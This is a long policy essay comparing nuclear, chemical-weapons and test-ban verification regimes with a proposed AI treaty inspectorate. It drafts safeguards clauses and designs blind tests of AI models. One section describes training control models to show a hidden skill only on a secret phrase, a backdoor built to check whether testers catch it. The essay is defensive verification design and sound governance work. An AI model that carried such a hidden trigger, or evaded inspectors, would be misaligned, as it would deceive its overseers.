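Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a special mandate from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the regular inspectors did not visit.

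The regular system concentrated on declared material, and inspectors on routine visits had access only to agreed "strategic points". The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed the state's agreement. If the state refused, as North Korea did in 1993, the agency could turn to its Board of Governors, which could demand access but could not force it.

The IAEA worked on a remedy under Programme 93+2, and its secretariat put a formal draft to the Board in June 1996. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, including Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, opposed a strong text because it would not apply to the United States. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as its NPT obligations allowed. The Board approved the model Protocol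 in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and each state then had to conclude its own protocol.

The Protocol widened both what states report and where inspectors may go:

- States report on the whole fuel cycle, from mining to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and government plans for the next ten years.
- They report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment.
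- Inspectors have "complementary access", a right to check for undeclared activity. As the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains, they can go to a location that the agency specifies on 24 hours' notice, and to certain places at declared sites on two.

At a location the state has not declared, inspectors mainly take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, which laboratories then check for particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are very hard to clean away, so a visit of a few hours can reveal work that stopped years before. AI inspectors would have no equivalent trace to look for. An operator could wipe the disks and remove the chips in the 24 hours before the visit, and inspectors would find only a building with a large power supply and good cooling.

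The verification research group VERTIC warned in *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011) that the IAEA is much less able to detect undeclared activity without the Protocol's measures. The states that most interest the inspectors may decline the Protocol or stop applying it. Iran signed its Protocol in 2003, applied it voluntarily until 2006 and provisionally from 2016, and stopped in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

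### From a finding to the Security Council: Iran

The inspectors' findings go to the Director General, who reports them to the Board of Governors for a decision. The Board can declare that a step is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it without delay. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that any has. The state can take most disputes over its agreement to arbitration, but it cannot challenge this finding there.

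The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

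The second case has gone much worse. The IAEA (2025) lists five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 in which the Board called it essential and urgent for Iran to meet its obligations. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation with the agency, citing its security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

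Iran later agreed on a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites. It cancelled that process when the Board passed another resolution that November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

The Board needed a separate vote to send its finding to the Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). It held that vote on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after the finding. The resolution passed 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Arms Control Association, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any action in the Council, and they already block the work of the UN committee that oversees sanctions on Iran (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran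 to Security Council*).

By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities for 17 months. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts Iran's most dangerous material, by the agency's last figure, at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency is supposed to verify such material every month. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

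Iran argues that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The four Western powers replied that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning and that they have long been ready (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's legal duty has not changed, but its complaint raises a problem for an AI treaty, because a register of data centres would also show an attacker where to strike. MIRI's draft treaty would permit strikes on data centres as a last resort.

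Wasil concludes that enforcement depends on the great powers, since the IAEA can investigate and report but not punish. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports such an agency but draws a similar lesson from the 2025 war. The IAEA had access to much of Iran's programme and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but Iran was bombed anyway. Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors could measure large-scale enrichment but could not establish whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed on that question. For AI, the equivalent might be establishing whether a company has quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research.

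Nevertheless, because the agency measured the uranium before the war, governments know how much of it inspectors can no longer see. A treaty body for AI could provide the same kind of knowledge even if its council were deadlocked.

### Where the institutes fit: the national authority

INFCIRC/153 obliges every state to run its own system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. A national authority gathers measurements from the plants, makes sure that operators keep records for at least five years, and reports to the IAEA. The agency must make full use of this system and avoid needless duplication, but it must also verify the system's findings through independent measurements.

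The quality of the national system affects how closely the agency inspects. The criteria include how promptly the state reports, whether its figures agree with the inspectors', and how independent plant operators are from the national authority. A state with a competent and independent authority can therefore expect inspections to disrupt its plants less.

AI safety institutes are more like these national authorities than like the IAEA's inspectorate. Each works for its own government, deals mostly with domestic companies, and could send its results to an international body. Under a treaty modeled on nuclear safeguards, the British institute's report on a British model would be part of Britain's declaration, and international inspectors would test it before anyone relied on it.

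Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an institute might be the only one able to run the most sensitive tests on its own country's models, and other states would have to take the results on trust. To avoid this, international staff could watch some of the tests and repeat a random sample. The home institute could still do most of the testing.

The same arrangement counts against turning the Network into the inspectorate. Its members would have to check either their own declarations or one another's. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, but the IAEA also verifies their material. An AI treaty would similarly need some staff who did not answer to any of the institutes' governments.

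Most institutes would have to change even to become good national authorities. A nuclear authority has legal power over operators, which the British and American institutes lack. The EU's AI Office comes closest because it has compulsory powers. It also has a nuclear precedent in Euratom, which keeps nuclear accounts for EU countries and deals with the IAEA on safeguards. But no institute keeps an inventory of chips, which would be the starting point for accounting under a compute limit.

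### Which IAEA tools transfer

Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and leaves aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in model development and in computing hardware, then considers how difficult the technology would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want the tool, and whether it could be ready within a year. The study discusses three tools in detail.

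The IAEA's Open Source Information System rates highest. It searches news, journals, company announcements and social media twice a day, and tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle. Analysts then check the entries for their assigned countries. A similar system for AI could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer, but it would miss whatever people kept secret.

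Voluntary reporting receives a middle rating. States can tell the IAEA about trade or research they are not obliged to declare, or report more often than their agreements require. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding summaries of compute, incidents and outside audits, but this depends on companies being willing to publish them.

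The physical inventory listing is an itemised account of all nuclear material in a plant. Its AI equivalent would be a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec gives it a low rating because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

The ratings are highest for tools that need the least consent, so they are a better guide to what can start now than to what a treaty would need. A database of public information would help inspectors decide where to look, but the hardware list would be the basis of their accounts. Governments could start that list before an international body exists. In the nuclear system, a plant reports to its national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Similarly, a country could pass a law requiring data centres to report their hardware to a national office, and two or more institutes could agree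 on a common format. There would then be years of records by the time a treaty was agreed.

Krawec also recommends adopting the IAEA's practice of cross-checking different kinds of information. For AI, inspectors could compare a company's declared compute with its electricity use and with public records of its chip purchases. The company would have to falsify all three consistently to hide a large training run.

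### A draft agreement for AI

An AI safeguards agreement could follow INFCIRC/153 and the Additional Protocol fairly closely. The draft below assumes a treaty that bans training any model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP unless international inspectors supervise.

1. Undertaking. Each party accepts verification of all advanced AI chips in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The last phrase would reach chips that a government controls in another country.
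2. Equal application. The duties apply to every party, including those with the leading developers.
3. Military use. A party may keep inspectors away from the content of military work, but must declare how many chips it uses and accept a check that they do not carry out a forbidden training run.
4. National authority. Each party gives an office the legal power to demand records from developers, cloud companies and data centres. This office may be its AI safety institute, provided that it is independent of the companies.
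5. Declarations. Within 30 days the party lists its chips, their locations and any large training runs. It reports changes monthly and submits the design of a new data centre before the chips arrive.
6. Accounting. For each cluster, the authority reports the computing that the chips could have done, the work it has confirmed and the difference. Inspectors check a random sample.
7. Access. Inspectors may visit declared sites on 24 hours' notice and sometimes without notice. They may visit any other location on 24 hours' notice, or less if there is evidence that someone is removing equipment.
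8. Inspectors. A party may refuse an individual within 30 days, up to a fixed number of refusals a year. Former inspectors may not work for a developer for a set period.
9. Secrets. Code, weights and training records stay on the party's premises. Managed access may limit what inspectors see, but not prevent them from checking compliance.
10. Model tests. If the treaty also limits capabilities, the national institute tests each declared model, and inspectors observe or repeat some of the tests.
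11. Findings. The head of the inspectorate reports to a council of states. The council may act if inspectors cannot verify compliance, without having to prove a forbidden run.
12. Annexes. The council may revise technical figures without amending the treaty.

The third clause departs from the nuclear precedent. INFCIRC/153 allows a state to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the material but cannot inspect it during that use. A similar exemption for military data centres would defeat an AI treaty, because an army could train a forbidden model there.

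The annexes would have to define a significant quantity of chips. About a month of training on 10,000 Nvidia H100s reaches the limit, so 10,000 would be a reasonable starting figure with monthly checks. But if training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the equivalent figure would be about 3,300 chips after one year and about 1,100 after two. The IAEA can use fixed quantities for plutonium because plutonium's physical properties don't change. An AI inspectorate would need a new figure every year, and it would have more sites to check as the figure fell.

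Iran's case suggests an addition to the eleventh clause. The Board took nearly 15 months to pass its finding to the Security Council, and inspectors had lost track of the uranium long before then. An AI treaty could make the report automatic if a party refused access for, say, 14 days. It could also specify consequences that need no further vote, such as a halt to chip exports, which Belfield's chip agreement might allow. The exporting states would still have to carry out the halt.

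### The case against the nuclear comparison

Krawec notes that critics often dismiss the comparison because of differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states, and cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

AI has no equivalent of nuclear material for inspectors to count. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a store is missing from the inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory of models would show no loss. Chips can be counted, but they are more like the machines that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself, and the models they produce can be sent over a network. Brundage thinks the concentrated chip supply chain is still easier to monitor than the nuclear one, given that at least nine countries have nuclear weapons. That supports a limit on training,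 but it does not help inspectors find out who has a copy of an existing model.

Critics also point out that private companies build the most advanced AI. Private ownership is only a partial obstacle, since a state with a safeguards agreement answers for all nuclear activity in its territory, whoever owns the plant, and American law already lets international inspectors into private premises. The larger difficulty is that an AI treaty would have to impose its strictest inspections on the United States and China, where these companies are based. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily and on their own terms. The IAEA therefore has no experience of compulsory inspections in the most powerful states, and even its dispute with Iran, a much weaker country, ended in deadlock.

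The third objection is that AI changes too fast. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for a weapon, which left time for diplomacy if Iran broke the rules. Brundage warns that some dangerous steps in AI might take only hours or minutes, though others may take months. A flexible annex would help a treaty keep up with better training methods, but a visit at 24 hours' notice could not catch a change that takes an hour. Inspectors would need instruments running continuously in the data centre, and the treaty would have to specify who may order a shutdown when an alarm goes off.

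## National laboratories working for the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans these weapons. The OPCW's own inspectors collect samples, but laboratories in its member states do much of the analysis.

Many of these laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries. Britain's is the government defence laboratory at Porton Down, and one of Russia's is part of the Ministry of Defence. Governments can still accept the results because the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, control the process. The Secretariat tests the laboratories, chooses which will examine a sample, and does not tell them which vial came from the site. AI safety institutes also belong to governments, and a treaty body could use them in the same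 way without letting them run it.

### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in a member state can apply to become a designated laboratory, which allows it to analyse samples for the OPCW. It needs accreditation under an international quality standard and good grades in the OPCW's proficiency tests, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. In these tests, chemists have to identify unknown chemicals in samples. They have 15 days to examine six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. The samples could contain any of a practically unlimited number of chemicals relevant to the treaty.

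The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples, which contained seven hidden chemicals, and a Spanish one reviewed the answers. The OPCW (2026) graded the 25 regular participants as follows:

| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Fewer than six, but more than half | 3 |
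| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

Laboratories get no credit for identifying a chemical correctly unless their data support it. The Hungarian army's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for each one. The 12 laboratories that got an A included some from China, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so laboratories from countries whose governments rarely trust one another had all met the same standard.

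To be designated, a laboratory must have entered at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. It must normally enter at least one test a year. After any error, it must explain the cause and the remedy before entering another test. If a designated laboratory fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status. In both cases the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, stops sending it real samples.

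The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries on 23 March 2026. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Poland, Romania, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom had one each. Four of the 29 were suspended. Judging by the published grades, these were the laboratories in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of the two in India. Laboratories that analyse blood and tissue need a separate designation with its own tests.

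No African laboratory was on the list. The OPCW pairs less experienced laboratories with stronger ones and lets newcomers take a proficiency test ungraded. Kenya's government chemists took the 58th test this way and identified three of the seven chemicals with sufficient data. Kenya also belongs to the AI Network, where newer institutes could use the same kind of practice.

A new kind of test takes a long time to develop. The OPCW has been working towards one for biological toxins since 2016. By March 2026 it had held seven exercises and two trial tests, and it still described the second trial, which focused on ricin, as a step towards an official test (OPCW, 2026).

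### From the site to the laboratory

At an inspected site, the state's representatives usually take the sample, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from the OPCW's laboratory, describes how the inspectors then split the sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one as a reference, the inspectors analyse two on site, and they set aside five in case other laboratories need them. A state that doubts the result can therefore analyse its own portion.

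The inspectors' main instrument separates a sample into its components and measures their masses, and software compares the results with a database of known chemicals. A company can insist on a restricted analysis to protect its trade secrets, but this may prevent the chemists from identifying everything in the sample. The OPCW considers false positives the biggest challenge, because wrongly reporting a banned chemical could have serious political consequences.

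If the inspection team wants further analysis, the Director-General can send portions of a sample to other laboratories, and the convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine them. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the sample's whole journey. A laboratory in Singapore prepared an imitation sample, and the leader of the OPCW team split it, sealed the vials and packed them into a container. The container went by air to Luxembourg and then by road, with an escort, to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands.

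Staff there checked the seals and weights of five vials. They locked two away and prepared the other three for laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. Each laboratory received three vials that it could not tell apart:

- the sample from the site
- a control sample, to which the OPCW had added a known chemical
- a blank, which was a similar liquid without any of the chemicals the treaty lists

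The control and the blank show how far to trust a laboratory's result. A laboratory that misses the chemical in the control may also have missed something in the real sample. If it finds a banned chemical in the blank, it has probably contaminated the vial or misread its instruments.

All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank and found the same listed chemical in the sample. One also found a second chemical, but only after concentrating the sample heavily. The exercise had a minimum concentration for reporting, which helps the OPCW tell a real disagreement from a difference in sensitivity.

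Transport caused more trouble than the chemistry. Bad weather held up the British container overnight, and the American one left three days late because an airport clearance had not arrived. The exercise also exposed weak security at the OPCW's laboratory. The OPCW concluded that the laboratories would have to sign secrecy agreements and that future proficiency tests should include the same combination of unmarked samples, controls and blanks.

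The IAEA also relies on national laboratories. It gives each environmental sample a code that conceals its origin before distributing it. An older paper, *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, gives a practical reason for using national laboratories. The agency's own laboratory could handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, and the number of samples had doubled in a decade from about 300 to 600 a year. By about 2023 the network had grown to 26 laboratories in 14 countries, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by SRNL, one of its American members. An AI agency could face a similar capacity shortage if it had to test every declared model itself.

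### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. The British government's laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. No other laboratory had yet confirmed this when the British government accused Russia, which denied involvement.

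Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance, which a member can request for an incident on its own territory. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), a team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. It took blood from the three patients after checking their identity documents, and collected samples from places that might still be contaminated. It also obtained portions of the samples British officials had taken, to check the British analysis on the same material.

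Four designated laboratories did the analysis, two for the blood and two for the environmental samples. On 12 April, about three weeks after the visit, the OPCW reported that their results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and that the poison was very pure. Anyone who still disputed the identification now also had to dispute the results of four more laboratories, which had tested samples that the OPCW collected itself.

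Russia tried to do so two days later. RFE/RL reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Moscow had confidential information from a Swiss laboratory, which had found BZ, a chemical that temporarily incapacitates people, in the samples. He also said that Western countries had possessed BZ. The Director-General replied on 18 April, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), that the control sample had contained an ingredient of BZ. He said that two laboratories had correctly reported the ingredient and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury.

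The control had worked, since both laboratories found a chemical they had no reason to expect. But the secrecy around it made the OPCW's answer harder to check. Lavrov had named the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes the laboratory telling Russian media that its contract did not allow it to confirm or deny anything. The Secretariat also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. Governments therefore had to accept the Secretariat's word about what it had put in the control vial.

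The OPCW did not determine who made or used the poison, and its public summary did not name the chemical. Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson called it a Novichok in the British government statement *Salisbury incident*. The summary contains no finding about the nerve agent's origin, although the newspaper Dawn reported that the OPCW had confirmed it came from Russia.

A second poisoning that summer gave the chemists a better sample. Dawn Sturgess died and Charles Rowley fell ill in nearby Amesbury, where police found a small bottle in Rowley's house. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) identified the contents as the same chemical used in Salisbury, at 97–98% concentration. The OPCW could not tell from the impurities whether the two came from the same batch, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture and nobody knew how the bottle had been stored.

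Testers who examined a stolen or leaked AI model might similarly prove that it can carry out a cyberattack without learning who trained it or whether a government had approved. Attribution would require other evidence and a mandate to look for it. The OPCW's Secretariat had no power to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria until the organization's members voted to grant it in June 2018.

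### The inspection no one requests

Designated laboratories can only examine samples that someone has collected, and a state that breaks the treaty is unlikely to invite inspectors as Britain did. The convention therefore provides for challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

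This is a stronger right than the IAEA's special inspection, which needs the inspected state's agreement. But no state had used it by about 2014, according to the OPCW, and no request has become public since.

In April 2018, after a chlorine attack in Douma, the United States, France and Britain bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. One of the targets was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had found no listed chemicals or prohibited activity on a visit in November 2017.

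Greengarden does not treat that visit as proof of innocence. Syria had delayed the first inspection of Barzah until more than five weeks after receiving notice, and the inspectors did not see every area. They might also have missed the significance of any chlorine there, because it has many lawful uses and counts as a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. A challenge inspection would have had its own difficulties, such as negotiating the boundary of the inspection area with Syria.

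A government that suspects a violation has other reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The request could reveal what its spies know, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can cite the result as proof of its innocence. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. An AI treaty could include challenge inspections for emergencies, but it would be unwise to depend on them. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites, or the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, do not require one government to accuse another.

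### Blind tests for AI models

An AI treaty could first use blind tests to decide which institutes qualify. A small international secretariat would make seven copies of an openly available model and train some of them in a skill, such as exploiting one kind of software flaw. It would train some of these to show the skill only when the user enters a secret phrase. Each copy would get a random code name, and only the secretariat would know which was which. The institutes would have a few weeks to report which models had the skill, along with the records others would need to repeat the result.

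A yes-or-no question is easier to guess than the name of a chemical. An institute that tossed a coin for each of the seven models would get all seven right once in 128 attempts. But if it needed the grades the OPCW requires in three consecutive tests, its chance of qualifying would be

(1³ + 3 × 1² × 7) ÷ 128³ = 22 ÷ 2,097,152,

or about one in 95,000. The first term is the chance of three A's and the second that of two A's and a B. The requirement for evidence would make it even harder to qualify by luck.

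To test a developer's model, the secretariat could then choose two qualified institutes from outside the developer's country. It would give each institute three models under code names: the developer's model, a control with a hidden skill, and a blank. If an institute missed the control's hidden skill, the secretariat would not accept its favourable report on the developer's model.

A blank sample would be harder to make for AI testing than for chemistry. The OPCW can analyse a liquid in advance and confirm that it contains no listed chemicals, but nobody can yet prove that a capable model lacks a skill. The secretariat could use an older, weaker model whose limits are well known, but testers would probably notice the difference. They might also recognise the developer's model from its style or knowledge, even if the secretariat removed its name. The institutes would then know which result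 mattered to their governments.

#### Keeping the weights at home

A developer would not want to send a copy of its model's weights to two foreign governments, because the copy is the whole product, whereas a factory owner gives up only a few millilitres of liquid. The secretariat could instead leave the weights in a guarded computing centre in the developer's country and pass the testers' instructions to all three models through a single connection. The connection would have to allow further training as well as ordinary questions. The secretariat could use the hash method described earlier to check that the developer had supplied the right model.

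When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample taken on American soil leave the country for analysis. Because the United States has two designated laboratories, it can have two analyses done without sending anything abroad. Insisting on the same arrangement for AI could weaken the testing system, because China would have little reason to believe two American institutes about an American model, even if they agreed. Foreign testers would need the right to travel to the model, or at least to test it remotely.

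#### Too few testers

After almost three decades, the OPCW had only 25 laboratories in good standing in March 2026. In the AI Network's latest joint exercise, only the British, Australian and EU members ran the cyber tests. If the treaty barred institutes from testing models made in their own country, only two of the three could test a British model, and suspending either would leave fewer than the required two.

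The OPCW designates individual laboratories, and any laboratory in a member state can try to qualify. An AI treaty with the same rule could accept a Chinese university or a non-profit evaluator without first admitting it to the Network. The Network's existing members would also have to qualify one by one, and some might fail. Before a treaty exists, they could hold practice rounds in which one institute prepares the models and another marks the answers, dividing the work as the South Korean and Spanish laboratories did for the OPCW.

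#### When two institutes disagree

The Network's pilot showed that competent institutes can get different scores from the same model. If two institutes each have an 80% chance of finding a forbidden ability that a model has, and their errors are independent, both will find it 64% of the time, only one will 32% of the time, and neither will 4% of the time. A treaty that required both to find the ability would therefore clear the model 36% of the time.

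The secretariat would do better to pass the successful institute's method to the other institute without saying who devised it. If the second institute can repeat the result, the model has the ability, and the difference in skill no longer matters. Sharing the method does not help when both institutes miss the ability, which is more likely if they use the same methods. In the worst case, they would always make the same mistakes, and both would miss the ability 20% of the time. The secretariat should therefore choose institutes that work differently, even though common methods make their scores easier to compare.

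The secretariat could also avoid a dispute like the one over the control sample in the Salisbury case. Before the tests begin, it could publish a hash of a file that contains a list matching code names to models and a long random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the contents. After the results are in, it would share the file with the states on the treaty's council. Any of them could then calculate the hash and confirm that the secretariat had not changed the list since publishing it.

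## The Group of Scientific Experts and the nuclear test monitoring system

The Network could hold practice rounds without waiting for a treaty. Seismologists worked that way for twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. From 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts (the Group), made up of government appointees, designed a system to detect underground nuclear tests. The Group tried it out worldwide three times, and the last version became the core of the treaty's monitoring system. This is the closest precedent for turning the Network into a treaty's technical body, because the Group had no power over anyone and countries took part voluntarily.

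### A mandate to design, not to negotiate

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. Earthquakes and quarry blasts do the same. Seismologists know roughly how fast the waves travel, so they can use arrival times at several stations to work out where and when an event happened. To tell a bomb from an earthquake, they look at depth, since nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. They also compare the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, which are usually weaker for an explosion.

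Some events remain ambiguous, and in the 1950s their number was a political question. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss a network of up to 170 control posts. The network, which was never built, would have required inspectors to visit the sites of events it could not identify. The Soviet Union estimated 20 such events a year, and the United States estimated 100.

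After another expert meeting in 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson of Sweden's defence research institute were convinced that occasional meetings would achieve little, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Their institute had once been responsible for developing a Swedish nuclear weapon, according to VERTIC's *Science a force multiplier for disarmament* (2019), but since 1972 it had supported Sweden's disarmament diplomacy. Sweden proposed the group to make at least partial progress while the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether a test ban could be verified (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). The Geneva disarmament conference, now called the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

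The Group's task was to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system's stations, communications and data centres, not to negotiate a treaty. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) describes the work as neither a substitute for negotiations nor a commitment to start them. A government that did not want a treaty could therefore still send seismologists to the Group.

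By 1978 the Group had a basic design for more than 50 stations around the world, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process it. The Group spent the next 18 years finding out what problems this design would have.

### Three worldwide tests

| | First test, 1984 | Second test, 1991 | Third test, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
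| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |
| Data | Measurements of each signal | Measurements and segments of the recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations |
| Approximate volume | 2.6 megabytes in two months | 500 megabytes in six weeks | 1 million megabytes a year |

In the first test, analysts at each station noted when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Most countries sent these figures as text messages over the network that weather services use. The three centres used them to compile daily lists of seismic events. A fourth centre, in Lima, never became fully operational, partly because the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

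The Group reported in the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) that communications were the weakest part. About a quarter of the data never reached any centre. The centres received 89% of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere but only 44% from those in the southern, where there were fewer stations and each one mattered more. Nearly half of the messages that arrived had some irregularity, including one that arrived 24 times, and staff spent hours correcting them by hand.

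The centres' lists also differed. Over the 49 days of the main phase, Moscow listed 415 events, Stockholm 761 and Washington 757. Stockholm and Washington each listed 87% of Moscow's events, while Moscow listed less than half of theirs. The Group attributed the differences mainly to technical causes. The centres had not received the same data and used different criteria for accepting an event. Stockholm and Washington used a common program that could define an event from a few stations, while Moscow's program needed more than eight or ten to locate one reliably.

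In the last two weeks the centres exchanged their lists and tried to explain the differences. During that time Moscow's list included 69% of Stockholm's events, compared with 47% over the whole main phase, although general improvements in the system may account for part of the rise. Comparing their work similarly helped the institutes in the Network's pilot.

In the second test, countries also sent segments of the recordings themselves, so that a centre could check a station's readings. High-speed links joined the centres. The share of messages with format errors fell below 2%. Early in the test, on 29 April 1991, a large earthquake struck the western Caucasus. Its aftershocks, 114 on that day alone according to a catalogue cited by Ringdal and Kvaerna (1993), put a heavy load on the national and international centres. Most of the final lists came out a day or two behind the seven-day schedule.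 NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated that the network detected 90% of events worldwide at magnitude 4.7. An explosion of a few kilotons in hard rock produces a signal of about that magnitude.

Even with better data and daily exchanges, the centres often did not report the same events. The Group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that only about 40% of the events had been reported by all four centres, and about 60% by at least three. Many of the reported events were small blasts in European quarries, since about half the stations were in or near Europe, but the Group still thought the differences needed further study.

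The group then redesigned the system around a single data centre, so there would no longer be four lists to reconcile. About 50 primary stations would send their recordings continuously, and 100 or more auxiliary stations would send theirs on request. The centre would estimate an event's location from the primary stations' recordings, then request recordings from the auxiliary stations most likely to improve the estimate.

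The third test began on 1 January 1995 with a centre in Arlington, Virginia. It analysed 20,224 events in its first year, with one long interruption when a disk failure stopped work for seven days. The Group gave a frank account of the remaining faults in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996):

- In 1995 the software missed 30% of the events in the final bulletin, and analysts had to add them. New programs cut this to 15% in 1996, but about half the events in the best automatic list were still errors or had too little data behind them.
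- For most events, the area of uncertainty was larger than 1,000 km², equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 18 km. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 km², so inspectors might have searched in the wrong place. Small trials gave much better locations after seismologists had calibrated the network with events whose position they knew.
- Most national data centres kept office hours, so a fault at night or on a weekend could cut off a station's data for a long time.

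The Group found that solving all the problems with a new operation generally took a year. An AI inspectorate that first tried out its procedures after a treaty took effect could expect a similar delay.

### From prototype to treaty system

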